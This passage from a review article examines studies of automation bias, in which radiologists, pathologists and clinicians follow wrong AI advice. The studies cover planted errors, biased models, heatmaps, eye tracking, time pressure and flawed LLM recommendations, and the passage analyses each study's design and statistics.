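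A wrong BI-RADS category can matter a great deal or very little. A radiologist who changes "suspicious" to "benign" on the AI's advice may miss a cancer, whereas one who changes "suspicious" to "probably cancer" would normally send the woman for a biopsy in both cases. The table counts these errors equally. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez adds that the AI's error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use and that nothing depended on the answers. Sánchez's conclusion seems right that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but doesn't measure how susceptible they are in routine screening.

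### False alarms and false all-clears on chest X-rays

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, an experimenter read out a result of "normal" or "abnormal" for each X-ray, and the same word appeared on the image.

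The researchers made up the AI results and used the same ones in all three sessions, under the cover story that the radiologists were trying out several AI programs. The results were correct for 78 X-rays, false positives for eight normal ones and false negatives for four that showed cancer. One radiologist did not fully believe the cover story, so the analysis includes only the other five.

The sessions differed in how the AI's result was handled. In one, the radiologists were told that the result would not be saved. In the other two, they were told that it would be kept on file, and in one of these the image also showed a box around the suspicious area whenever the result was "abnormal".

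| Session | Missed cancers, on the 4 false all-clears | False positives, on the 8 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists made more errors of both kinds, so a general change in caution cannot explain these figures. On the X-rays where the AI result was correct, they did better with it than without it.

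False alarms swayed the radiologists more than false all-clears did. Unaided, the radiologists were right about nearly all of the four cancers but only about half of the eight normal X-rays, so they had proportionally far fewer correct judgments to lose on the normal ones. Assuming that nobody switched from a wrong answer to a right one, the radiologists lost between 18% and 31% of their correct judgments on the cancers after false all-clears, and between 60% and 71% of those on the normal X-rays after false alarms. The normal X-rays must have looked ambiguous for half of the unaided answers to be wrong, and a reader who is unsure has more reason to listen to advice.

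Telling radiologists that the AI result would be deleted, rather than kept on file, lowered false positives from 86.0% to 80.5%. Missed cancers also fell, from 33.0% to 26.7%, but that difference was not significant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are reluctant to disagree with an AI on the record because agreeing feels safer if a lawyer later reviews the file. The files in this study carried no legal risk, so a real record could have a larger effect.

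Radiologists missed the four cancers less often when the AI's results came with boxes (20.7% versus 33.0%), even though none of these cancers had a box, because boxes appeared only on "abnormal" results. Bernstein and colleagues propose that the boxes saved effort on other images and left the radiologists with more attention for these four. A simpler explanation is that the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time.

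Either way, the effects rest on very few readings. Five radiologists each read four cancers per session, which makes 20 cancer readings, so the apparent benefit of the box amounts to two or three readings. The effect of deletion on false positives amounts to about two readings out of 40. The study gives good evidence that wrong AI results mislead radiologists, but its findings about boxes and records are worth testing again with many more readers.

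### Radiographers and students

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a real AI with natural errors. The participants, 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students, completed an online survey on their own devices, often a phone. Each looked at three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, drawn at random from a pool of 21. For each image they said whether they saw anything abnormal, then answered again after seeing a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI. At the end of each examination they saw the AI's verdict and its percentage confidence, then gave a final answer. The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

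When the AI's verdict was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points among radiographers, from 68.6% to 64.3%, and by 9.6 points among students, from 59.0% to 49.4%. When it was right, accuracy rose by 14.7 points among radiographers and 13.0 among students. Both groups were therefore more accurate on average with the AI, even though it performed only slightly better than chance.

The drops may understate the harm from wrong AI suggestions, because participants gave their first answers one image at a time and their final answers after seeing the whole examination. Seeing all the images probably helped them whatever the AI's verdict was. The survey also asked for an answer after all the images and before the AI's verdict, but Rainey and colleagues left it out of the analysis.

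The difference between students and radiographers is also uncertain. The percentages are averages across examinations, some of which had only a few answers. Counting every answer equally gives a drop of 4.1 points for radiographers and 6.4 for students, based on only 39 and 53 final answers after a wrong verdict.

On examinations with an abnormality, the heatmap lowered average accuracy from 66% to 58% before participants had seen any verdict. Showing which parts of an image an AI relied on therefore does not necessarily help people catch its mistakes. A coarse heatmap is harder to check than a box marking a specific location because people have to interpret it first.

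### Whether expertise protects image readers

When the suggestion was wrong, Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. They also scored 1.2 on a measure of bias toward suggested categories that were too high, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 4.0 for the inexperienced group. Experience may have protected them from the wrong suggestions, but without an unaided read, the difference could also reflect skill, because someone who can already read mammograms has their own answer to fall back on.

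*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared nine readers' assessments of 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's marks pointed to aneurysms (bulges in an artery) that were not there. In readings of these falsely marked scans, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable without AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. All three groups were about equally good at clearing these scans unaided, so a difference in starting skill cannot explain why only some of them were swayed by the AI. But with nine readers split into three groups, one stubborn or suggestible reader could shift a group's results.

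*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study of trainees in breast imaging, reports that wrong estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases, while the accuracy of residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation held steady. Even with correct AI output, the early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of the malignant cases, so part of their difficulty was that they had not yet learned the task.

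Experience seems to offer less protection when the AI fails to mark something. In Taib and colleagues' mammography study, veteran screening readers still did much worse on cancers that the AI missed. An expert can examine and dismiss a false mark, but has to find an unmarked cancer before judging it. This would also fit the trainees' results, since a resident can check even a wrong risk estimate against the image. No study here tested the idea by showing the same experts both kinds of error on images of matched difficulty.

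Less experienced readers may also benefit most when the AI is right. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore without planted errors, found that AI raised accuracy from 75.8% to 78.9% for junior residents and from 76.1% to 80.4% for senior residents. Consultants' accuracy went from 82.3% to 83.9%, which was not a significant change. The study grouped readers by rank, which avoids measuring skill and improvement on the same cases. However, Yu and colleagues found no link between years of experience and benefit among practising radiologists, so the difference may be mainly between readers who are still learning to read a type of image and those who have learned.

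### Why the effects differ so much

The main results side by side show how little the studies have in common:

| Study | Wrong AI output | Comparison | Correct in the comparison | Correct with wrong AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | 20 of 30 cancers; natural errors on selected cases | Different readers without prompts | 46% with no prompt; 66% with prompts in the wrong place | 21%; 53% |
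| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms; planted | Same readers on other mammograms, with right suggestions | 80–82% | 20–46% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, cancers | 4 of 45; planted | Same readers and X-rays, without AI | 97% | 67–79% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, normal X-rays | 8 of 45; planted | Same readers and X-rays, without AI | 49% | 14–20% |
| Rainey and colleagues | 9 of 21 examinations; natural | Same people's answers minutes earlier | 69% for radiographers; 59% for students | 64%; 49% |

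The gaps between the last two columns can't be meaningfully averaged. Only Dratsch and colleagues' gap, of 37 to 60 points, includes the benefit of correct suggestions. The tasks also differ, since a reader choosing among several BI-RADS categories can be wrong in more ways than one making a yes-or-no decision on a CT scan. In Rainey and colleagues' survey, participants committed to an answer just before they saw the AI's output, which may have made them less willing to change it.

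The choice of cases also affects how much harm a study finds. Bernstein and colleagues planted their false all-clears on cancers that radiologists almost always caught unaided, which left plenty of room for harm. Real systems tend to miss harder cancers. The CAD software mostly missed cancers that readers also found hard, and a software miss does no harm if the reader would have missed the cancer anyway. But errors on obvious cancers are also easier to notice, so planting them there could make readers look more alert than they would be in a clinic.

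The harm to expect in practice depends on how often the AI is wrong, so none of these gaps measures it alone. Suppose an invented screening programme has 60 cancers among 10,000 women, and the AI marks 54 of them. A missing mark lowers the reader's chance of catching a cancer by 25 percentage points, as in Alberdi and colleagues' comparison, and a correct mark raises it by 5 points. Readers then miss 1.5 more of the 6 unmarked cancers and catch 2.7 more of the marked ones, a net gain of 1.2. In a test set with 20 unmarked cancers and 10 marked ones, the same reader behaviour loses 5 cancers and gains 0.5, a net loss of 4.5 that makes the AI look dangerous.

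An experiment in which nearly a third of the suggestions are wrong overstates how often readers meet mistakes in practice, but it may understate how badly each one misleads them. People watch a system less closely when it seldom fails, so the 25 points might not stay the same in a clinic, where each error could do more damage.

It is also unclear how much of this is specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. By contrast, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that second readers had about twice the odds of reaching a correct final decision when the mistaken first opinion came from an AI as when it came from a colleague, though they also dismissed a few correct AI warnings.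 A study that compares wrong AI advice only with no advice cannot distinguish automation bias from a general readiness to listen to a second opinion.

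## Eye tracking and changes of mind during AI-assisted reading

When a reader misses a cancer that the AI left unmarked, researchers cannot determine from the final answer alone how the miss happened. Alberdi and colleagues, for example, could not tell whether the lack of prompts had made their readers search less carefully or dismiss what they saw. Eye tracking can help by recording where a reader looks and for how long. Researchers can also compare a reader's first and final answers to see whether the reader abandoned a judgment after seeing the AI's.

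An eye tracker shines infrared light at the reader's eyes and films the reflections, which software uses to calculate where on the screen the reader is looking (RSNA, *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, 2025). The eyes move in jumps, and researchers use the pauses between jumps, called fixations, to classify missed cancers. In a search error, the reader never looks at the cancer. In a recognition error, the reader looks too briefly to recognize it, and in a decision error, the reader looks for long enough but judges it harmless. Telling readers to keep searching might prevent a search error but would do little about a decision error.

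### Ten screening readers and the cancers their AI missed

Taib and colleagues tracked their ten readers' eyes in both rounds of their mammography experiment, first without AI and then with it. Median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, so the typical reader caught 10 of the 14 missed cancers alone and only five or six with the AI. AuntMinnie reports a p value of 0.002 for this drop. If the researchers compared the ten readers' scores, as the medians suggest, that is the lowest p value their test can produce, and it occurs only when every reader does worse with the AI.

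The changes in gaze were much smaller. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, or about one fewer in a 30-second reading. On the normal mammograms with false marks, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it. The abstract by Taib and colleagues reports these shorter fixations for the normal mammograms, as does a passage from the full paper that Hall quotes, but AuntMinnie and Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* report them for the missed cancers.

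The drop in fixation rate could easily be due to chance. Its p value was 0.03, and the researchers examined at least two gaze measures on at least three kinds of case. With six independent comparisons and no real effects, at least one p value would be 0.03 or lower about 17% of the time. The evidence for shorter fixations on false alarms is stronger, with a p value of 0.001, but the difference of 0.02 seconds is very small.

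The readers always had the AI in the second round, so they may also have looked less because they had seen the images before. Taib and colleagues found no change in fixations when the AI was right, which counts against that explanation because familiarity should have affected those cases too.

### Skepticism or reassurance

The false alarms are harder to interpret. The typical reader correctly cleared five or six of the 14 falsely marked mammograms with the AI, compared with three when reading alone. Taib and colleagues suggest that readers may dismiss false marks, and describe a "quicker, more superficial review" of them. Hall goes further, taking the result as a sign that readers' skepticism is reasonably well calibrated. That interpretation is generous, since the typical reader still recalled about 60% of these healthy women.

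Skepticism is also a poor explanation for the improvement. A reader who ignores the AI's marks should clear about as many women as when reading alone. To clear more, readers must have either taken something on the screen as evidence that a woman was healthy or become less willing to recall anyone.

The AI's suspicion scores could have provided that evidence. The system displayed every region that scored 10 or more out of 100, so a mammogram could count as a false alarm even if all its scores were low. In the normal case where the number of readers making a false recall fell from six to two, the three marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10. These scores may have reassured readers who were worried about the mammogram. Readers may also have dropped their suspicion of one spot because the AI had marked only other spots. Either would be deference to the AI, which also led readers to miss cancers.

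The gaze data fit this account slightly better. Readers could not know which marks were false, so if they had stopped taking marks seriously, they should have looked less at correct ones too. A general reluctance to recall remains possible, however. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, another experiment with a high proportion of cancers, AI lowered sensitivity by 7%, raised specificity by 28% and cut reading time from 21 seconds to 13. Researchers could separate reassurance from reluctance by comparing recalls for false marks with high and low scores. Recalls should fall mainly for low-scoring marks if the scores reassured readers, but for all marks if readers were generally reluctant to recall.

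### When a narrower search helps and when it harms

AI can also change where people look while making them more accurate. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 screening radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without AI. The AI scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

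| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | No |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | No |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds | No |
| Share of breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | Yes |
| Fixation time on the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds | Yes |
| Time until first fixation on the cancer | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | No |

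The area under the curve is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case. The radiologists got better at this ranking while spending more time looking at the cancer and less at the rest of the breast. The AI did not lead them to the cancer any sooner. The researchers compared gaze before and after the AI marks were switched on, so the radiologists could apparently turn them on during a reading. They may often have found the cancer before they saw any mark, in which case the benefit would come from a longer second look.

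The improvement may also have had little to do with gaze. A radiologist who moved their rating towards the AI's score would rank cases better without seeing anything new in the image. Gommers suggested in the RSNA release that low scores probably reassured radiologists and high scores prompted a more careful look, which would combine both effects.

A narrower search does little harm when the AI marks the right place, because readers give more attention to the area containing the cancer. When the AI misses the cancer, the same habit draws their attention away from it. Gommers and colleagues report averages over all cases, which could hide worse reading of the few cases where the AI missed a cancer. According to the release, over-reliance could lead to missed cancers, but the risk is relatively low because the AI is about as accurate as a radiologist. That accuracy makes AI misses less common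 but does not help readers catch them.

Narrower search alone probably can't explain the drop in sensitivity that Taib and colleagues saw. Coverage in the Gommers experiment fell by about 14%. If a reader's chance of catching an unmarked cancer fell by the same proportion, sensitivity would fall from 71% to 61%. With the 6% drop in fixation rate that Taib and colleagues measured, it would fall only to 67%. It fell to 39%. Most of the extra misses may therefore have been decision errors, in which readers saw the cancer but dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. Pesapane's claim that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism" is too strong. But a fixation rate for the whole image could hide a large change at the site of the cancer. To find out, researchers would need to measure how long readers looked at each missed cancer.

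AI marks don't always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that the researchers had prepared to imitate an AI system. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray and looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. They always read with the boxes first and without them second, the reverse of the order in the Taib experiment. If people look less at images they have read before, that could explain part of the results of both experiments, but not why the boxes led radiologists to the lesions sooner.

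The averages also hid large differences between the three radiologists. On 12 X-rays where the simulated AI missed the lesion and marked nothing else, one radiologist got eight right without the AI and two with it, while the other two improved slightly. The radiologist who got worse was also the fastest and looked at the smallest share of the lungs on X-rays with correct boxes. One reader and 12 X-rays are weak evidence, but a fast reader who searches only part of the image has few chances to find a lesion the AI missed.

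Disease was far more common in all these experiments than it would be in a clinic. Two-thirds of the Taib cases and half of the Gommers cases were cancers, compared with about 0.4% of women in North American screening. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the Harvard professor Wolfe notes that people miss disease more often as it becomes rarer. A reader who expects cancer in one case out of 250 has much less reason to keep searching an unmarked mammogram than one who expects it in every second case.

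### Looking is not the same as checking

People can look at the evidence and still accept a wrong suggestion. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), 56 medical students and doctors judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI gave wrong advice on six of the X-rays. Participants looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often when the advice was wrong, but those who received no explanation still followed it about 49% of the time. In 37.5% of the trials with wrong advice, they did so without zooming in on the X-ray.

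Their eye movements suggest that they noticed a conflict, but the X-rays with wrong advice may also have been harder to read, since the same six were used for every participant. The researchers adjusted for difficulty only with a rough rating of their own, and they caution that frequent switching can reflect uncertainty as well as checking.

Answers can also change without any clear difference in gaze. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, asked eight students and trainee radiologists to complete a checklist for each of 35 chest X-rays. When an AI prefilled the checklist, the readers' agreement with experts rose from 0.60 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and their time per X-ray fell from 37 seconds to 25. No gaze measure differed significantly between the blank and prefilled checklists. Eight readers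 are too few to rule out a moderate difference in gaze, but the gaze measures alone would not have shown that the AI changed the readers' answers.

### First and final answers in pathology

Comparing answers before and after AI advice detects a change of mind more directly. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with a real AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

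This percentage matters because some genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells to work. Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25%, and counted an estimate as right if it was on the same side of the threshold as the true value. They counted automation bias when an expert changed a right estimate to a wrong one after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. They use "anchoring" for any pull towards the AI's figure, even if the expert's estimate stays on the same side of the threshold.

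To measure that pull, they fitted an equation for the final estimate:

Final estimate = constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

Suppose the true value is below 25%. If the expert first estimates 20% and the AI estimates 40%, the expert's final estimate, leaving out the constant, is about 29%. That is above the 25% threshold, so it counts as automation bias. If the expert first estimates 10% and the AI estimates 30%, the final estimate is about 19%. The AI shifts the estimate by the same amount in both cases, but the second answer is still correct, so only the anchoring measure detects the shift.

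The experts crossed the threshold to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 29 of these and a right answer to a wrong one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues therefore report an automation bias rate of 7%, or 38 out of 560. The over-reliance rate defined earlier would be higher because its denominator includes only cases in which the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. If there were 112 such cases, for example, the rate would be 34%.

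The AI overturned more right answers than it corrected wrong ones, even though it brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Both can happen because a decision changes only when the estimate crosses the threshold, so a small shift near the threshold can reverse a decision that a large improvement farther away would leave unchanged.

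Some of these reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists' estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and an expert who said 23% one day might say 27% two weeks later without any advice. This variation also affects the equation. If an expert ignored the AI and made a fresh estimate, that estimate and the AI's would both tend to be near the true value, so the equation would still give the AI some weight. Agarwal and colleagues used other radiologists' readings to correct for such variation. Rosbach and colleagues had no second unaided round with which to measure it.

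For the same reason, it is hard to tell how well the experts distinguished good advice from bad. The AI's advice had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts may have recognized poor advice and partly discounted it. But a new estimate made without the AI would also tend to be closer to the AI's figure when that figure was accurate.

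A weight of 0.44 is not necessarily a bias, because if two equally good estimators make independent errors, the best way to combine their estimates is a simple average, which gives each a weight of 0.5.

A change of mind does not reveal its cause. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their first reading of a mammogram after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, they were about equally likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, that they trusted it more than themselves, or that the reason was something else or unclear. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A study that records only final categories would miss these changes in confidence, which could make a resident less likely to ask a colleague to check a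 wrong answer.

### Time pressure

In each round, the pathology experts assessed half of the images with a 10-second countdown on the screen. The countdown did not make automation bias more frequent. Experts changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it.

Rosbach and colleagues argue that time pressure made these errors worse. The final estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points in the 19 cases without a countdown and 27.8 points in the 19 cases with one. But the errors varied widely within each group (standard deviations of about 17 and 21 points), so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

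There is better evidence that experts relied on the AI more when they were rushed. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it, their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. However, the scale measures how far an estimate moved but not in which direction. An expert who first says 30%, sees the AI say 40% and then says 20% has moved away from the advice, yet scores 0.33. Hurried estimates are probably more erratic, which could affect the score even if trust stayed the same.

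Relying more on the AI under pressure may also be sensible, because the countdown makes the expert's own estimate less reliable but doesn't affect the AI's. Without AI, the countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With AI, the error rose from 11.7 to 12.2, but the difference between the two increases was not significant.

Time pressure in a hospital also differs from the experiment's fixed countdown. Pathologists hurry because many specimens are waiting, but they can spend longer on a difficult one by taking time from the others. The experts facing the countdown could not do that, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether busy pathologists slow down for the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong.

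## Randomized trials with patient vignettes

The radiologists and pathologists in the experiments above mostly judged one image or one measurement at a time. In much of medicine, a doctor must also read a history, weigh the examination and laboratory results, name the likely disease and decide what to do next. Vignette trials test AI advice on this broader task by giving clinicians prepared cases, often with an image attached. Clinicians can take part online in a few minutes, so researchers can recruit hundreds of them, whereas many reader studies have a few dozen or fewer.

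Researchers can also randomly assign whether a doctor sees right or wrong advice on a given case, so that differences in difficulty average out. In Han and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the X-rays with wrong advice may have been harder to read. Each clinician in the main randomized trials saw only six to nine cases, so the results describe groups much better than individuals.

### The same advice under two labels

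Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history, to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each case came with advice in the form of a list of findings and a diagnosis. Each participant received correct diagnoses for six cases and wrong ones for the other two, which were chosen at random. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI model, CHEST-AI, and others from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. The researchers described both as performing on par with experts in the field.

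Radiologists scored 40 percentage points higher when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and the other physicians scored 38 points higher. Because everyone saw exactly two wrong diagnoses, we can also estimate each score from the shares of participants who rejected both or accepted both.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was right | About 90% | About 75% |
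| Correct when the advice was wrong | About 50% | About 38% |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 42% |

Gaube and colleagues counted rejecting a wrong diagnosis as correct even if the physician then proposed another wrong one, so the scores measure how often people accepted and rejected advice. The internal and emergency physicians accepted about 62% of the wrong diagnoses and rejected about a quarter of the right ones. They scored about 66% overall, but would have scored 75% by accepting everything. Radiologists scored about 80%. Because there was no group without advice, the 40-point gap cannot separate the harm from wrong advice from the help from right advice. The gap in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography study has the same problem.

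Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible" and found that none of the traits they measured predicted susceptibility. This may be because physicians differed little in how readily they accepted wrong diagnoses. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each one, about 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both by chance. In the data, 28% accepted both and 28% rejected both. For the other physicians, the same calculation predicts that 39% would accept both and 14% would reject both, and the observed figures were 42% and 17%. Two cases per person are too few to identify a gullible type of doctor, and these figures are only weak evidence that one exists.

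The label on the advice made no significant difference to anyone's accuracy, but it did affect how radiologists rated the advice. On a seven-point scale that combined agreement, usefulness, trust and willingness to consult the source again, they scored advice labeled as AI about half a point lower than the same advice labeled as human. The other physicians' ratings showed no significant difference. Radiologists did not follow the AI-labeled advice noticeably less often, so a study that only asked about trust would have made them seem warier of AI than their decisions showed. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists really thought.

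Radiologists rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice, and both groups were less confident in their diagnoses when those diagnoses were wrong. Many of them apparently sensed a problem but accepted the suggested diagnosis anyway. The task may have encouraged this, since it was a 10-to-15-minute survey with a raffle as the reward. Physicians also saw the advice before forming their own view, whereas doctors normally look at a case before asking a colleague.

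### A biased model and its heatmaps

A trial with an unaided baseline comes closer to measuring harm. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant saw up to nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. According to The Hospitalist, the first two vignettes had no AI, the next six included an AI model's ratings, and the last included the opinion of a hypothetical colleague.

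Some of the ratings came from a model that the researchers had trained to be reasonably accurate, and others came from models they had deliberately trained to be biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers also randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see explanations, which were heatmaps laid over the X-rays.

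| AI model | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | Not applicable |
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Systematically biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

These percentages are per judgment, not per patient. Clinicians made three judgments per patient, so the 11.3-point drop under the biased model amounts to about one additional mistake for every three patients. Most of the drop was in specificity, so the additional mistakes were mainly commission errors, in which clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have.

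The drop is better evidence of harm than anything in the Gaube trial, because it compares the same clinicians with and without AI. It is still an imperfect measure of over-reliance. The unaided vignettes always came first, so practice or fatigue could have shifted the later scores a little, though neither would explain why accuracy rose with one model and fell with the other. A biased model can also be right by chance, as when an 83-year-old does have pneumonia. The 11.3-point drop would then average the effects of right and wrong ratings, and the effect of wrong ratings alone would be larger.

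The heatmaps were meant to help clinicians notice the model's bias. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted features such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these explanations obvious and had expected participants to notice. Clinicians were 2.2 percentage points more accurate with the heatmaps than without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The heatmaps may still have helped slightly, but a benefit of that size would offset only about a fifth of the accuracy lost with the biased model.

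One reason may be that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a model's output but not why that is a problem. A clinician has to recognize the highlighted area as bone, realize that bone reveals age and conclude that the output reflects age rather than disease. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that an AI model could be biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, so many of them had no reason to look for such a mistake. They were also clinicians who treat patients, and people who read images for a living might have understood the heatmaps better. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* also raises the possibility that explanations help more when the advice is right.

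The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of their models transparent so that clinicians can review it, but this kind of transparency did not make these clinicians a reliable check on a flawed model.

### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

Both trials tested short, fixed suggestions about chest X-rays. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, gives longer advice about the whole case. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues later published in NEJM AI, tested what happens when that advice contains mistakes. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

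The physicians had 75 minutes to work through six vignettes. For each, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o and the usual reference sources. One group of 22 received six recommendations without planted errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. The trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

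Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. The scoring plan in the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) awarded points for listing three plausible diagnoses, giving the findings that supported and opposed each one, choosing the best diagnosis and proposing sensible next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. For the top diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points.

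The 14-point gap is an average over all six vignettes, so it understates the gap on the three with flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three vignettes with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Scores also varied more in the group with planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7), as they would if participants did well on three vignettes and badly on the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, and the planted errors are unlikely to have misled the rest.

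However, the two groups may not have done equally well on the vignettes without planted errors. A physician who noticed a planted error in the second case could have become suspicious and ignored good advice in the third and fourth. This compensatory skepticism would also lower the group's average, so the 14-point gap would include both over-reliance and under-reliance. Comparing the groups vignette by vignette, in the order each physician saw them, would show how much of the gap came from each.

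A larger problem is that no physicians in the trial worked without AI. The comparison group had error-free advice, so this gap too mixes the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. A planted error lowered scores by about 28 points if physicians working alone would have matched the comparison group, but had no effect if they would have scored 28 points below it.

An earlier trial by the same team suggests that the missing help could be a large part of the gap. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians in Pakistan who had also been through AI training worked on up to six vignettes each. Those with access to GPT-4o averaged 71.4% and those with only conventional resources averaged 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points, which is almost the same as the 28-point gap estimated above for the flawed vignettes. The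 planted errors could therefore have left physicians roughly where they would have been without AI, although the match is partly coincidence because the two trials tested different physicians and their scores were at different levels.

Qazi and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude in their abstract that the errors degraded performance "by inducing automation bias". A physician who has no idea what is wrong with the patient and follows a bad suggestion has made a mistake, but has not abandoned a correct judgment. Some of the 44 probably did abandon one, since Jabbour and colleagues found a clear loss against an unaided baseline, but the number is unknown.

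A third group without AI would have separated the two effects. A smaller trial at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, had such a group. In it, 22 physicians read 16 vignettes either without AI or with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, which omitted the correct one in half of the cases. With 11 physicians in each group, the trial could detect only large effects, but a bigger trial could use the same design.

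### Whether the source of the advice matters

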